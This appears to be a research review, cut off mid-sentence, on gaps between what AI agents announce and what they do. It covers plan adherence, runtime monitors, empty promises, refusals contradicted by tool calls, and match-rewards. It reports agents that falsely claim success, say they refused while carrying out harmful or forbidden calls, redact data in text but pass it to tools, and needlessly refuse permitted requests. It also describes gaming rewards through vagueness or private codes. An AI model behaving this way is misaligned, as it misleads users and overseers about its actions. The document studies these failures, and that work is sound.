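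Agents mostly did worse on longer plans, partly because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent that carries out each step in order with probability 0.8, independently of the others, will complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a nine-step plan 13% of the time. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web roughly fit a constant chance of about 81% per step, but Gemma's results on ALFWorld don't fit a constant chance. Gemma's rate for plans of four or five steps implies about 86% per step, which would give 36% for plans of six or seven steps, but the actual rate was 4.8%. One likely reason is that many of its longer plans were hierarchical. Its hierarchical plans averaged ten steps, and it preserved 0.8% of them.

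The test is too strict for sequential plans, because an agent that declares one has said it may change the later steps. Predefined plans, which the agent has declared it won't revise, are a fairer test of whether agents do what they announce. DeepSeek and Qwen each wrote enough predefined plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified to give a usable rate, and they preserved between 25.8% and 29.6% of them, so the gap remains for these plans too.

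These rates are rough because it can be hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71, with a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### What pulls an agent off its plan

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent using four models and eight variations on its instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. The plan came from the prompt, so these runs test whether agents follow instructions, not whether they do what they announce. But whatever causes an agent to depart from a developer's plan may also cause it to depart from its own. The phases are much easier to score than free-form steps. Two people and a program sorted 320 actions into phases with almost perfect agreement.

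If agents forget the plan, reminders should help. Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. Compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the others. Forgetting seems to explain some of DeepSeek-V3's departures from the plan, but the reminders must have helped the other models in a way the compliance score doesn't measure.

Habits from training also affect what models do. With no plan in the prompt, the small coding model Devstral went through the four phases in most runs. When the prompt put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral still wrote the test first. Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading the code to patching it.

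The latest tool output can also distract an agent. In one variation, where the plan began with running the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs and followed the plan poorly. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that intervenes when it detects a problem, such as a plan violation or an agent going back and forth between the same thoughts and actions. Many of these problems were common in unsupervised runs and absent from the final LivePlan runs. That is encouraging, but such a system will tend to reduce the signals it responds to whether or not the agent's work improves.

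### Making software enforce the plan

To fix this, Oota and colleagues take control of the sequence of steps away from the generic loop. The model declares a type of plan, and a fixed rule passes the task to a program written for that type. The predefined program works through the list of steps without changing it. The sequential program lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical program hands subgoals to separate calls to the same model. The search program writes up to four plans, carries out each in a fresh copy of the environment, and has a judge model choose the best run.

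The paper's main claim is that this nearly doubles the success rate on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Both results are for DeepSeek-V4 and come from using the best single program on every task, whatever type the model would have declared. The table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek solved under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
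|---|---|---|
| Generic loop, no plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| Generic loop, plan supplied as text | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Three runs without a plan, judge picks one | 0.526 | 0.410 |
| Predefined program on every task | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Sequential program on every task | 0.633 | 0.395 |
| Hierarchical program on every task | 0.840 | 0.442 |
| Search program on every task | 0.918 | 0.400 |
| Program for the type the model declared | 0.721 | 0.415 |

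When the software enforced the type that DeepSeek had declared, success rose to 0.721 and 0.415, higher than when the plan was supplied as text. But the models' choices of type seem to have had little to do with the task. In ten combinations of model and benchmark, those choices did no better than the same mix of types assigned to tasks at random.

If following the plan closely produced the gain, the predefined program, which is the strictest, should account for most of it. On ALFWorld, that program added 0.076 to DeepSeek's success rate, out of a total gain of 0.438, and only 0.01 to Qwen's. Gemma was the exception. Its success rate rose from 0.153 to 0.515 with the predefined program and to 0.600 with its best one. Gemma solved only 11% of the tasks in the generic loop without a plan, so it may have needed help with the loop itself. The predefined program also gives the model one step at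 a time, which changes how the model works as well as how strictly it is held to the plan.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the search program's lead, since three plain runs with the same judge reached 0.526 on ALFWorld. But the program's results depend on resetting the environment between attempts, which an agent buying travel tickets can't do.

The hierarchical program fixed the most bugs on SWE-bench Verified, but it completed very little of its plans, so carrying out the declared steps does not explain its better results. In the one run for which Oota and colleagues report these figures, DeepSeek planned 13.7 steps per task, completed 2.0 of them, and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks.

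The paper does not apply its pass-or-fail check to the enforced runs because the software guarantees the order of the steps, but the software doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every step in 58.7% of predefined plans and 37.1% of hierarchical ones, so many of these runs would also fail a check that required every step.

Most of DeepSeek's gain therefore seems to come from a better control loop, and a smaller part from fidelity. A cleaner test would keep the loop the same and vary only whether the agent can skip or reorder steps.

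### When an agent should depart from its plan

Higher-rated plans did not lead to more success either. On ALFWorld, a judge model gave the plans DeepSeek wrote for the generic loop an average of 2.84 out of 3, and DeepSeek solved 48% of those tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53, but it solved about 91% of the tasks with them. A judge that reads only the plan can easily miss a step that won't work.

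*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) checked plans against a formal model of each task, which the language models could not see. The formal model specifies what every action requires and changes, so software can determine whether each step is possible when the agent reaches it. In the hospital tasks, for example, a discharged patient leaves a dirty bed, so a plan that puts the next patient straight into it may look reasonable but cannot be carried out.

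Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. An agent that followed one of these plans faithfully would get stuck. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the problem applies to any model that can write a faulty plan, and a perfect adherence score on such a plan would be a bad sign.

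An agent has to detect a problem before it can sensibly depart from its plan. In a second part of the study, the models acted step by step and could look up the current state at any time, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Their best success rate was 40%, compared with 78% when they wrote out a full plan in advance, even though many of those plans were faulty.

The models also rarely gave up when they should have, recognizing that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Cohen and Levesque's rule lets an agent drop a goal once it believes the goal can't be achieved, but this doesn't help an agent that never forms that belief.

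An agent can also have good reason to skip a step that is possible. GPT-5 mini often left out the reproduction test when the bug was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. In some runs, writing the test did harm because the agent wrote a faulty one and then kept changing its patch to pass it. With no plan in the prompt, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Such cases were rare. After excluding those that could be luck, Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 per model out of 497 bugs. They also warn that the model may have seen the solution in training.

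Flawed instructions can also cause failures. Removing the reproduction or checking phase from the plan often hurt performance more than removing the whole plan, probably because models followed the incomplete version and skipped work they would otherwise have done. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this, since many of its runs ended in badly formatted tool calls.

Only 0.5% of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected were about agents that stuck to a plan after circumstances had changed. Complaints about departures from a plan were about 22 times as common. Agents that stick to outdated plans may be rarer, or users may blame the plan rather than the agent when it fails. Another factor is that users often see a departure only after it has happened. An agent that finds a calendar conflict with a planned train can write "The 9:40 won't work, so I'm going to look for an earlier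 train" before it acts, so that the user can object.

Scoring agents against their latest plan would reward this, but it would also give full adherence to an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to fit what it is about to do. Oota and colleagues' sequential program, which can rewrite the plan after every step, completed 100% of its planned steps on ALFWorld with all three models, but solved only between 55% and 66% of the tasks. The judge in that paper is instructed to score adherence against the revised plan. A useful score would also record how much of the original plan remained and whether the agent's observations justified each change.

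### Announcing a new approach and repeating the old action

*CURA* counts a say-do gap when an agent that is stuck writes that it will try something different and then repeats a recent action. The study covers 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent solved 290. A program searched the agent's reasoning for these announcements using sixteen phrase patterns, such as "different approach" and "not working". It treated two clicks as the same action if they landed in roughly the same place on the screen.

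Some of the gaps this method finds are false positives. "Try again" is one of the sixteen patterns, and an agent that writes "Let me try again" and repeats its action has done what it said. An agent may also start a new approach by clicking the same menu as before.

The signal carries some information. When runs were ranked by how often it occurred, a random failed run came above a random successful one 68.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Counting the agent's phrases about changing course, without checking them against its actions, predicted failure better, at 76.0%, and the total amount of text the agent wrote did better still, at 80.2%.

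*CURA* also includes an alarm that works while the agent is running. It combines six signals, including the recent frequency of the phrases, the amount of text and how often the agent sees new screens, but does not use the say-do gap. When the researchers set it to keep false alarms below 10%, it caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. Such an alarm is useful because the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs.

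The alarm misses failures that look like normal work. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When given correct content, the same agent scored 0.99. In four other tasks, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible. But an earlier check had wrongly approved the task, and the agent had instructions in its prompt not to question that check, so it continued and eventually reported success.

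The researchers advise against training an agent on its monitor's signals. If the say-do gap were used this way, the agent could most easily improve its score by no longer writing that it will change its approach, while repeating the same action as often as before.

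## Promises that cannot be kept and refusals contradicted by tool calls

If a chat assistant with no tools tells a user "I'll remind you tomorrow", it can't keep the promise, because it won't run again until the user writes. An agent that departs from its plan, by contrast, could usually have followed it. The assistant's log contains no action that contradicts the promise, so a check that compares announcements with actions may not detect the problem.

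### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment: the agent promises to do something once its turn is over, but its set-up gives it no way of doing so. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. They distinguish three types of failure, and one promise can fail in several ways:

- Capability failure: no tool performs the promised act. An agent without an email tool promises to email a summary.
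- Temporal failure: the act falls due when the agent isn't running, and the agent can't schedule anything.
- Agentive failure: someone else would have to act, and the agent has no way to pass the task on. "A colleague will call you back" is an example.

Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's set-up when it makes the promise. A developer can therefore detect an empty promise from a single turn, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps it.

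Under the definition, whether a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty depends on whether the agent has the tools to keep it.

| Tools available | Does the agent call one that sets the reminder? | Status of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | can't | Empty |
| Clock, calculator, document search | can't | Empty |
| The same, plus a scheduler and reminders | yes | Anchored |
| The same, plus a scheduler and reminders | no | Unanchored |
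| The same, plus memory across conversations | can't | Empty |
| The same, plus tickets to human staff | can't | Empty |

A promise is anchored if it is feasible and the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn. Tang and colleagues check only that the agent made the call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would still count as anchored. With the tools in the last row, "Someone will remind you" would be feasible, and filing a ticket in the same turn would anchor it.

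An unanchored promise leaves the user as badly off as an empty one if nothing else happens. But the agent could have set the reminder, and it still could if the user wrote again that evening. If the agent says "Done, reminder set for nine" when it has called no tool, that is a false report rather than a promise.

If we scored these cases by counting missing reminders the next day, we would call them all broken promises and miss what went wrong. An agent that had a scheduler but didn't use it should have acted differently, while an agent without one should have said something different. In terms of the two shopping lists, "I'll remind you tomorrow" belongs on the shopper's list. But it presupposes that the agent can send reminders, and that claim belongs on the detective's list, because an agent without a scheduler can't make it true by trying harder.

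### How often models make empty promises

To measure this, Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests to four open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The requests asked the models to set reminders, monitor things, call back, deliver something later or remember something for next time. The models answered each request under each of the five sets of tools in the table.

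Models with no tools and no information about when they would run failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have done something in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. It was highest for requests to remember something, at 82.0%, and was 18.8% for requests to monitor something.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools, because it usually declined or told users how to set the reminder themselves. It never falsely claimed to have completed the task in 5,860 responses across all conditions. However, it was also the study's judge, so it graded its own responses.

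The checker tends to overcount failures. When people reviewed a sample of responses, they agreed with 69% of the failures it had marked. If that share holds for all the failures it marked, and it missed none, the small models still fail 31.5% of the time without tools.

These rates are for requests that invite a promise, and people rarely made such requests of earlier chatbots. Tang and colleagues also ran the checker on about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 by assistants that had no tools. It flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they examined, so the true rate was probably closer to 0.4 per 1,000. Most of the other 42 were in text the user had asked for, such as a story or an email, or described what the assistant was about to do in the same reply.

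The role the developer gives a model also changes what it promises. When the small models acted as support agents for a utility company, they failed less often without tools (30.6%). But 27.3% of their promises depended on a colleague acting, compared with 1.3% when they were general assistants.

With a scheduler, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, which had failed in half of its responses without tools, backed 77.1% of its responses with a scheduler call. The other three did so in 45% to 49%. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B had declined more often without tools, and with a scheduler they still declined 9.3% and 15.0% of the requests they could have fulfilled. Some of their apparent honesty without tools may therefore have been a tendency to decline requests.

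### What the fixes cost in needless refusals

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. In the first, they told the model facts about its runtime, such as that it runs only when the user sends a message. In the second, they gave it a card of instructions, including one never to promise a later action it had not scheduled. In the third, they ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any reply the checker flagged.

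The table gives the results for the small models. A refusal is needless if the agent's tools could have fulfilled the request, so an agent without tools cannot make a needless refusal. The last two rows show the original rates adjusted by the reported changes.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Needless refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
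| Instruction card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The facts helped a good deal when the model had no way to act later, but hardly at all when it had a scheduler. The card more than doubled needless refusals, because models began declining requests for reminders they could have set.

Rewriting looks like the best of the three, but it can't add the missing tool call. The user learns that there will be no reminder and still has to set one. When the agent had a memory tool instead of a scheduler, rewriting raised needless refusals from zero to 5.0%. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so any failures it missed were neither rewritten nor counted. It caught 92% of failures in the human-labelled sample, which suggests this is a small problem.

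### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A refusal is also an announcement, since the agent says it will not do something. A single action can fulfil a promise to book a train, but an agent keeps a refusal only if none of its later tool calls does what it refused to do.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants who are single mothers. Each request came in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure, and under two system prompts, one of which included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The tools were ordinary office functions that also had legitimate uses.

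In 16,822 of about 194,000 runs, the model made a tool call that could change something and gave it substantive inputs. A judge model, o4-mini, read the final text and the calls from these runs. It judged that in 8.57% of them, the text refused or objected while the call carried out the harmful request. In 86.19%, the model complied without objecting. In most of the rest, it made a defensive call, such as reporting the request to the compliance department.

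The model's text was a poor guide to whether its tool call would have any effect. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those accompanied by a refusal or objection changed something, compared with 74% of those where the model simply complied.

The 8.57% average mostly reflects a few models. Llama 4 Scout refused or objected in 50.4% of its 272 cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 37.6% of its 1,603. These two models and Llama 3.3 70B account for about 62% of all contradictions. The rate for the remaining models is about 4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they have no rate.

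A model can also have a low rate of contradicted refusals because it does harm without objecting. Qwen3-14B carried out the harmful request in 46% of all its runs but refused or objected in only 4% of its substantive cases. An operator who chose between models by this measure of consistency would pick Qwen3-14B over Llama 4 Scout, which carried out the request in under 4% of its runs.

The judge's errors make the 8.57% uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand. They agreed with 14 of the 21 that the judge had called contradictions, and found 2 more among 24 that it had called plain compliance. Applying these proportions to all the cases gives

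(14/21) × 8.57% + (2/24) × 86.19% = 5.7% + 7.2% = 12.9%

with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. More than half of this estimate rests on two responses. Two other judge models gave rates of 8.2% and 6.9% on a shared sample where o4-mini gave 8.7%. That agreement is reassuring, but the three may make the same mistakes.

Some cases are hard to call contradictions. A user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector with 50,000 reais and record the payment as consulting. The model called the payment tool and changed the description, then confirmed both actions and warned that bribery is prohibited. The judge counted this as a contradiction, even though the model disclosed the act it objected to.

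### When the refusal came, and what it refused

The judge in *Lumen-bench* reads only the model's final text, written after its tool calls. The benchmark in Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) has the same timing problem. They gave six models requests for protected data, such as patient records, many worded to get around the models' safety training. They counted every run in which the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in a final message that contained no personal data.

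All six models sometimes refused a request but also attempted a forbidden tool call, even when the system prompt told them to check that a request was authorized before calling any tool. This happened in 219 runs under that prompt, about 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79.3%), compared with 7.2% of refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

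Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored the first message after all the calls had ended. Several different things could have happened:

- The agent refused and then made the call. It broke its announcement.
- The agent made the call and then told the user that it would not do such a thing. The refusal gave a false picture of what it had already done.
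- The agent opened the patient records and then declined to pass them on. It kept to that refusal, though it should not have opened the records.
- Software blocked the call, and the agent said that it could not access the records. That was true.

The last possibility matters because in a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls but the benchmark still counted the attempts. Of the 219 cases, 167 involved a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider these hard to explain as exploration, since the model made one call and stopped. But a model would also make only one call if it retrieved the data and then declined to share it because of what it contained.

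Other examples are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes blacked out social security numbers and dates of birth in its text while passing the real values to a tool. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) also reports that some agents proposed unsafe actions after refusing, which makes their refusals broken announcements. Preventing the actions did not always stop the agents from proposing them.

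To count broken refusals, a researcher needs to know the order of the messages and calls, and exactly what the agent refused to do. If a log contains both a forbidden call and a final refusal, someone reading only the text would miss the call. But the agent may not have broken its refusal, because the call may have come first or the refusal may have been about something else.

### Who may cancel a promise

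An agent can also be right not to do what it promised. Suppose Alice asks an assistant in her team's chat to book a room called Maple once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. If Alice writes "Don't book Maple" before the agenda is ready, the assistant is right to drop the booking. It would let her down if it dropped the booking because her colleague Bob wrote the same message.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, propose that only three kinds of people can release an agent from a promise: the person to whom it made the promise, someone that person has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorizes. Rank alone isn't enough, so by default Alice's manager can't release the agent from a promise it made to her. If Bob says that Alice has cancelled, the agent should ask her, and if he says that Maple is closed on Friday, it should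 check whether that's true.

Wei and colleagues built scripted chats around 15 situations that differed in who spoke and what they said. They crossed these with two operator policies, a short or long delay, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. Only one of the policies specified who could cancel a request. The researchers wrote the agent's promise, so the experiment, like Shi and colleagues' first, tests commitments that the model did not make itself.

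The study separates two errors. In an override, the agent carries out a promise after someone with the power to release it from that promise has done so. In an unauthorized release, the agent drops a promise because someone other than the person owed it said to, without asking that person. The table covers the 1,080 episodes not used to develop the test. The arrows show the change when the policy stated the rule.

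| Model | Dropped when nobody cancelled, no stated rule | Override | Unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% |

The first column is a baseline that shows how often agents drop promises for other reasons. Llama drops so many promises there that its apparent obedience to the wrong people is mostly forgetting. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from one faulty task, which asked it to post an announcement but didn't include the text. The model reasonably asked for the text and never got it.

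GPT-6.1 Sol's 28% average also combines very different results. Without a stated rule, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague directly told it to, but when a colleague only hinted, it usually asked the person who was owed the promise. The unauthorized-release figures before the arrows exclude the manager's direct cancellations, because Wei and colleagues accept that these cases have no single right answer unless the policy gives one. The same might be true of a colleague's cancellation in some workplaces.

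A match rate would misjudge these errors or miss them. In one run, a model answered the cancellation with "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." It then booked the room when the agenda was ready. The booking matches the model's original promise. Comparing the action with the latest announcement would catch this error, but it would wrongly pass an agent that told Bob it would drop the booking and did. To score both cases correctly, a researcher has to know to whom the agent owed the promise and whether that person had released the agent from it.

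Five of the six models also failed when a colleague tried to revive a promise that its owner had cancelled. When no rule was stated, they acted on the colleague's "go ahead with it after all" in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues gave the models different pieces of information to find out what caused each error. When the operator's policy was absent, stating the rule in one sentence cut Qwen3.8-27B's unauthorized releases from 64% to 37% but barely reduced overrides in the smaller models. A running note of each open promise and its owner raised Gemma's override rate from 53% to 74%. The note still listed the promise as open after its owner had cancelled it, and adding the cancellation brought the rate down to 32%.

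The models could also keep such a record themselves. When they had a ledger of their promises but no stated rule, overrides fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. But the models also recorded cancellations from people with no authority to cancel, in 42% to 85% of the runs where such a person spoke, and unauthorized releases rose. GPT-6 Luna gained the most from having both the ledger and the rule. It handled 83% of episodes correctly with both, compared with 49% with only the rule and 43% with only the ledger.

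## When a reward for matching words and actions makes messages honest

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An obvious way to get agents to do what they announce is to add a bonus to the score whenever they do. The aim would be to make their messages honest signals, which a listener can safely take at their plain meaning given the sender's incentives. How well this works depends heavily on who the listener is.

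### One announcement, one move

In this example, a speaker and a listener play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. The speaker announces C (cooperate) or D (defect), and then both move at the same time. The speaker earns 3 if both cooperate, 5 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. It also earns a bonus *b* if it makes the move it announced. The table gives the speaker's total against a listener that copies the announcement and against one that always defects.

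| Announcement | Move | Listener copies | Listener always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 + *b* | *b* |
| C | D | 5 | 1 |
| D | D | 1 + *b* | 1 + *b* |
| D | C | 0 | 0 |

Against the copying listener, the speaker gets 3 + *b* for keeping a promise to cooperate and 5 for breaking it. Keeping the promise earns more only if *b* exceeds 2, the amount the speaker gains by defecting on a partner that believed it. If the payoffs were ten times as large, the bonus would have to exceed 20. The size of this gain still matters after training, when the agent receives no bonus and has only the habits it learned. A habit of honesty learned when a lie would have gained 2 points may not last when a lie would gain 200.

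Against a listener that always defects, a false promise earns 1 and a truthful announcement of defection earns 1 + *b*, so any *b* above 0 makes the truthful announcement the better choice. The same is true of a listener that always cooperates, where the two options earn 5 and 5 + *b*. Neither listener's move depends on the message, so the speaker gains nothing by lying. A small bonus therefore makes an agent honest with listeners that ignore its messages, but the agent still lies to listeners that believe them.

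Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the checker catches a mismatch with probability *q* and otherwise pays the bonus anyway. Lying to the copying listener now earns 5 + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and honesty pays if

3 + *b* > 5 + (1 − *q*)*b*, that is, if *qb* > 2

The program that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran on Diplomacy messages had a recall of 0.71. With a checker that good, the bonus would have to exceed 2.8, and with one that caught a tenth of lies, 20. False alarms also raise the bonus needed, because they take it away from honest agents. If the checker wrongly marks a share *f* of kept announcements as broken, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*b* > 2.

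### Honest defection

With a copying listener and a large enough bonus, the speaker announces C and cooperates. But this cooperation depends on the listener copying. A selfish listener with the same payoffs defects even when it can trust the announced C, because it gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The speaker's best reply is then to announce D and defect.

Giving both players the bonus doesn't help. If they announce at the same time and the bonus is large enough that neither will break an announcement, choosing an announcement amounts to choosing a move, and each still does better with D. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude and GPT-5.2 agents at mixed tables came to announce their expensive orders truthfully, which is much the same outcome, reached without a bonus.

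So a developer who rewards agents for matching their actions to their words gets accurate announcements but may get no cooperation. Accurate announcements can still help the listener, because one that would otherwise have cooperated gets 1 instead of 0 if it believes a truthful warning.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *CoopEval* that neither cheap talk nor advance commitment by one player can resolve a social dilemma of this kind, because defection remains the better move whatever the other player does. All six models they tested always defected when they played such games once with no added device. Cooperation was highest with contracts, which are payments between players that depend on their moves, and with mediators, which are third parties that move on behalf of the players who delegate to them.

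In the example, suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay 3 to the player it exploited. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for defecting back. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The contract works because the payment depends on the move itself, whereas an agent can always collect a match bonus by announcing that it will defect and then defecting.

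### Earning the bonus without informing anyone

The example allows only two messages, both perfectly clear. An agent that writes ordinary sentences has more ways to collect the bonus.

An agent can earn a reward for matching its words and actions by being vague. "I'll do what's best for the group" fits any move, so no checker can find a mismatch, and a listener learns nothing from it. Models talk this way without any special training. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language model agents play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. The agents deceived mainly by equivocating, rarely by lying outright, and they equivocated more under social pressure. This seldom helped them win, but a bonus for matching words and actions would give them a reason to do it anyway. The trainer could reward only announcements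 that name a definite action, but someone would have to decide which ones do, and that proved hard in the Diplomacy studies.

An agent can also earn the reward by announcing only what is easy to do. If it gets a bonus for every match, it has an incentive to make many trivial announcements, such as that it will read the next message before replying, whereas a score based on its match rate encourages it to make very few announcements. The models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games kept promises of neutrality far more often than promises of support, so a match reward would push them towards promising neutrality even when their allies needed support.

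A third way to earn the bonus is to never change course. A travel agent might announce a train and then find a calendar conflict. If switching trains adds 2 points to its score and the bonus is 3, the agent earns more by booking the train it announced. A bonus of 3 deters both lies and useful corrections that would gain less than 3. Accepting corrected announcements would help, but only if they had to arrive early enough for someone to use them.

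An agent can earn the reward with a private code only if the trainer rewards correlation, such as mutual information, instead of a literal match. Six messages can be paired with six actions in 720 ways, which all earn the same reward, but only one uses the words in their plain sense. A partner that trains alongside the agent may learn its code and coordinate well with it, but a user who takes their messages literally will be misled.

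### Signals that nobody used

Researchers were rewarding agents for correlation between their messages and actions before language models could hold a conversation. The agents were small neural networks that started with no shared language and could send arbitrary symbols. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of this work, credits Jaques and colleagues with a measure called speaker consistency. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own trajectory, the sequence of states it has been in and actions it has taken. Lowe and colleagues used a version that relates the message to the action that follows.

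Lowe and colleagues distinguished two things that communication requires. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent would change its behaviour. Speaker consistency measures only positive signalling, and Lowe and colleagues found that their agents showed positive signalling even when they scrambled the messages.

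To test directly whether messages affected the listener, the researchers changed a message and calculated how far the other agent's choice shifted. In 89.3% of games with two options and 99.9% of games with eight, the measured influence was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect. The messages were mostly redundant. Both agents could see the payoffs, and a separate network could predict an agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message together. Agents like these could score well on speaker consistency even if their messages had no effect on the listener.

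Language models react to each other's messages, at least in some settings. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with small models and varied both the partner's last move and its current message. The message's effect on Gemma depended on the partner's last move. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-serving message raised Gemma's expected rate of switching moves by 11.9 percentage points if the partner had just cooperated, and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just defected. Communication is useful because listeners respond to messages, but this also means a speaker can gain by deceiving them.

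Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned positive signalling from a measure into a training objective. They started from the identity

*I*(*m*; *x*) = *H*(*m*) − *H*(*m* | *x*)

where *m* is the message, *x* is everything the speaker has experienced so far, and *H* is entropy, or unpredictability. The mutual information is high if the speaker uses its messages about equally often overall but predictably in any given situation. Maximizing it outright trained badly, so they rewarded a high first term and held the second near a target. They added a similar term that rewarded listeners for acting differently on different messages.

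In one task, a speaker and a listener each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. None of 50 pairs learned to communicate without the extra terms. The share that learned was 98% with the signalling term alone, 88% with the listening term alone, and 100% with both.

In a second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent (the finder) could find treasure but never reach it, and another (the collector) could reach it but had to search four tunnels. With both terms, the share of pairs that found a useful code rose from 28% to 94%. In a typical successful pair, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and for the rest of the game reported only whether the treasure was there. Even this limited report helped the collector, which reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101 when the experimenters filled the channel with the tunnel's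 symbol.

The symbols had no prior meaning, so any code would work. With English words, the same objective could produce fluent sentences that the agents use to mean something other than their ordinary English meaning. Eccles and colleagues also warn that most behaviour that scores well on these terms earns little in the task. They add that outside fully cooperative settings, an agent that signals and listens more becomes easier to exploit.

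A trainer can instead reward a message for its effect on the listener. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a game where crewmates look for a hidden imposter. A speaker earns a reward when its message moves the other crewmates' beliefs towards the true imposter. Vague messages earn nothing, and neither does a code that the listeners don't know. The method needs a trainer who knows the right answer, which for an announcement is the speaker's next move. A trainer could reward a speaker for improving the listener's forecast of that move. This would leave vague messages and private codes unrewarded, but a truthful "I'm going to defect" would still earn as much as a truthful promise to cooperate.

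### When other players punish broken contracts

The other players can also discourage lying, without any bonus from a trainer. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested this in Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. Their agents were not language models and exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. A contract limits the orders that two players may give on the next turn. One protocol allows only peace agreements, while the other uses contracts that name every order both players will give. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't.

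The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator chooses its best orders assuming its partner will comply. The deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always complied, as the worked example predicts when listeners believe the speaker and there is no bonus.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators make no more deals with a player that has broken one. Sanctioning Agents go further and attack the culprit's prospects, choosing orders that maximize

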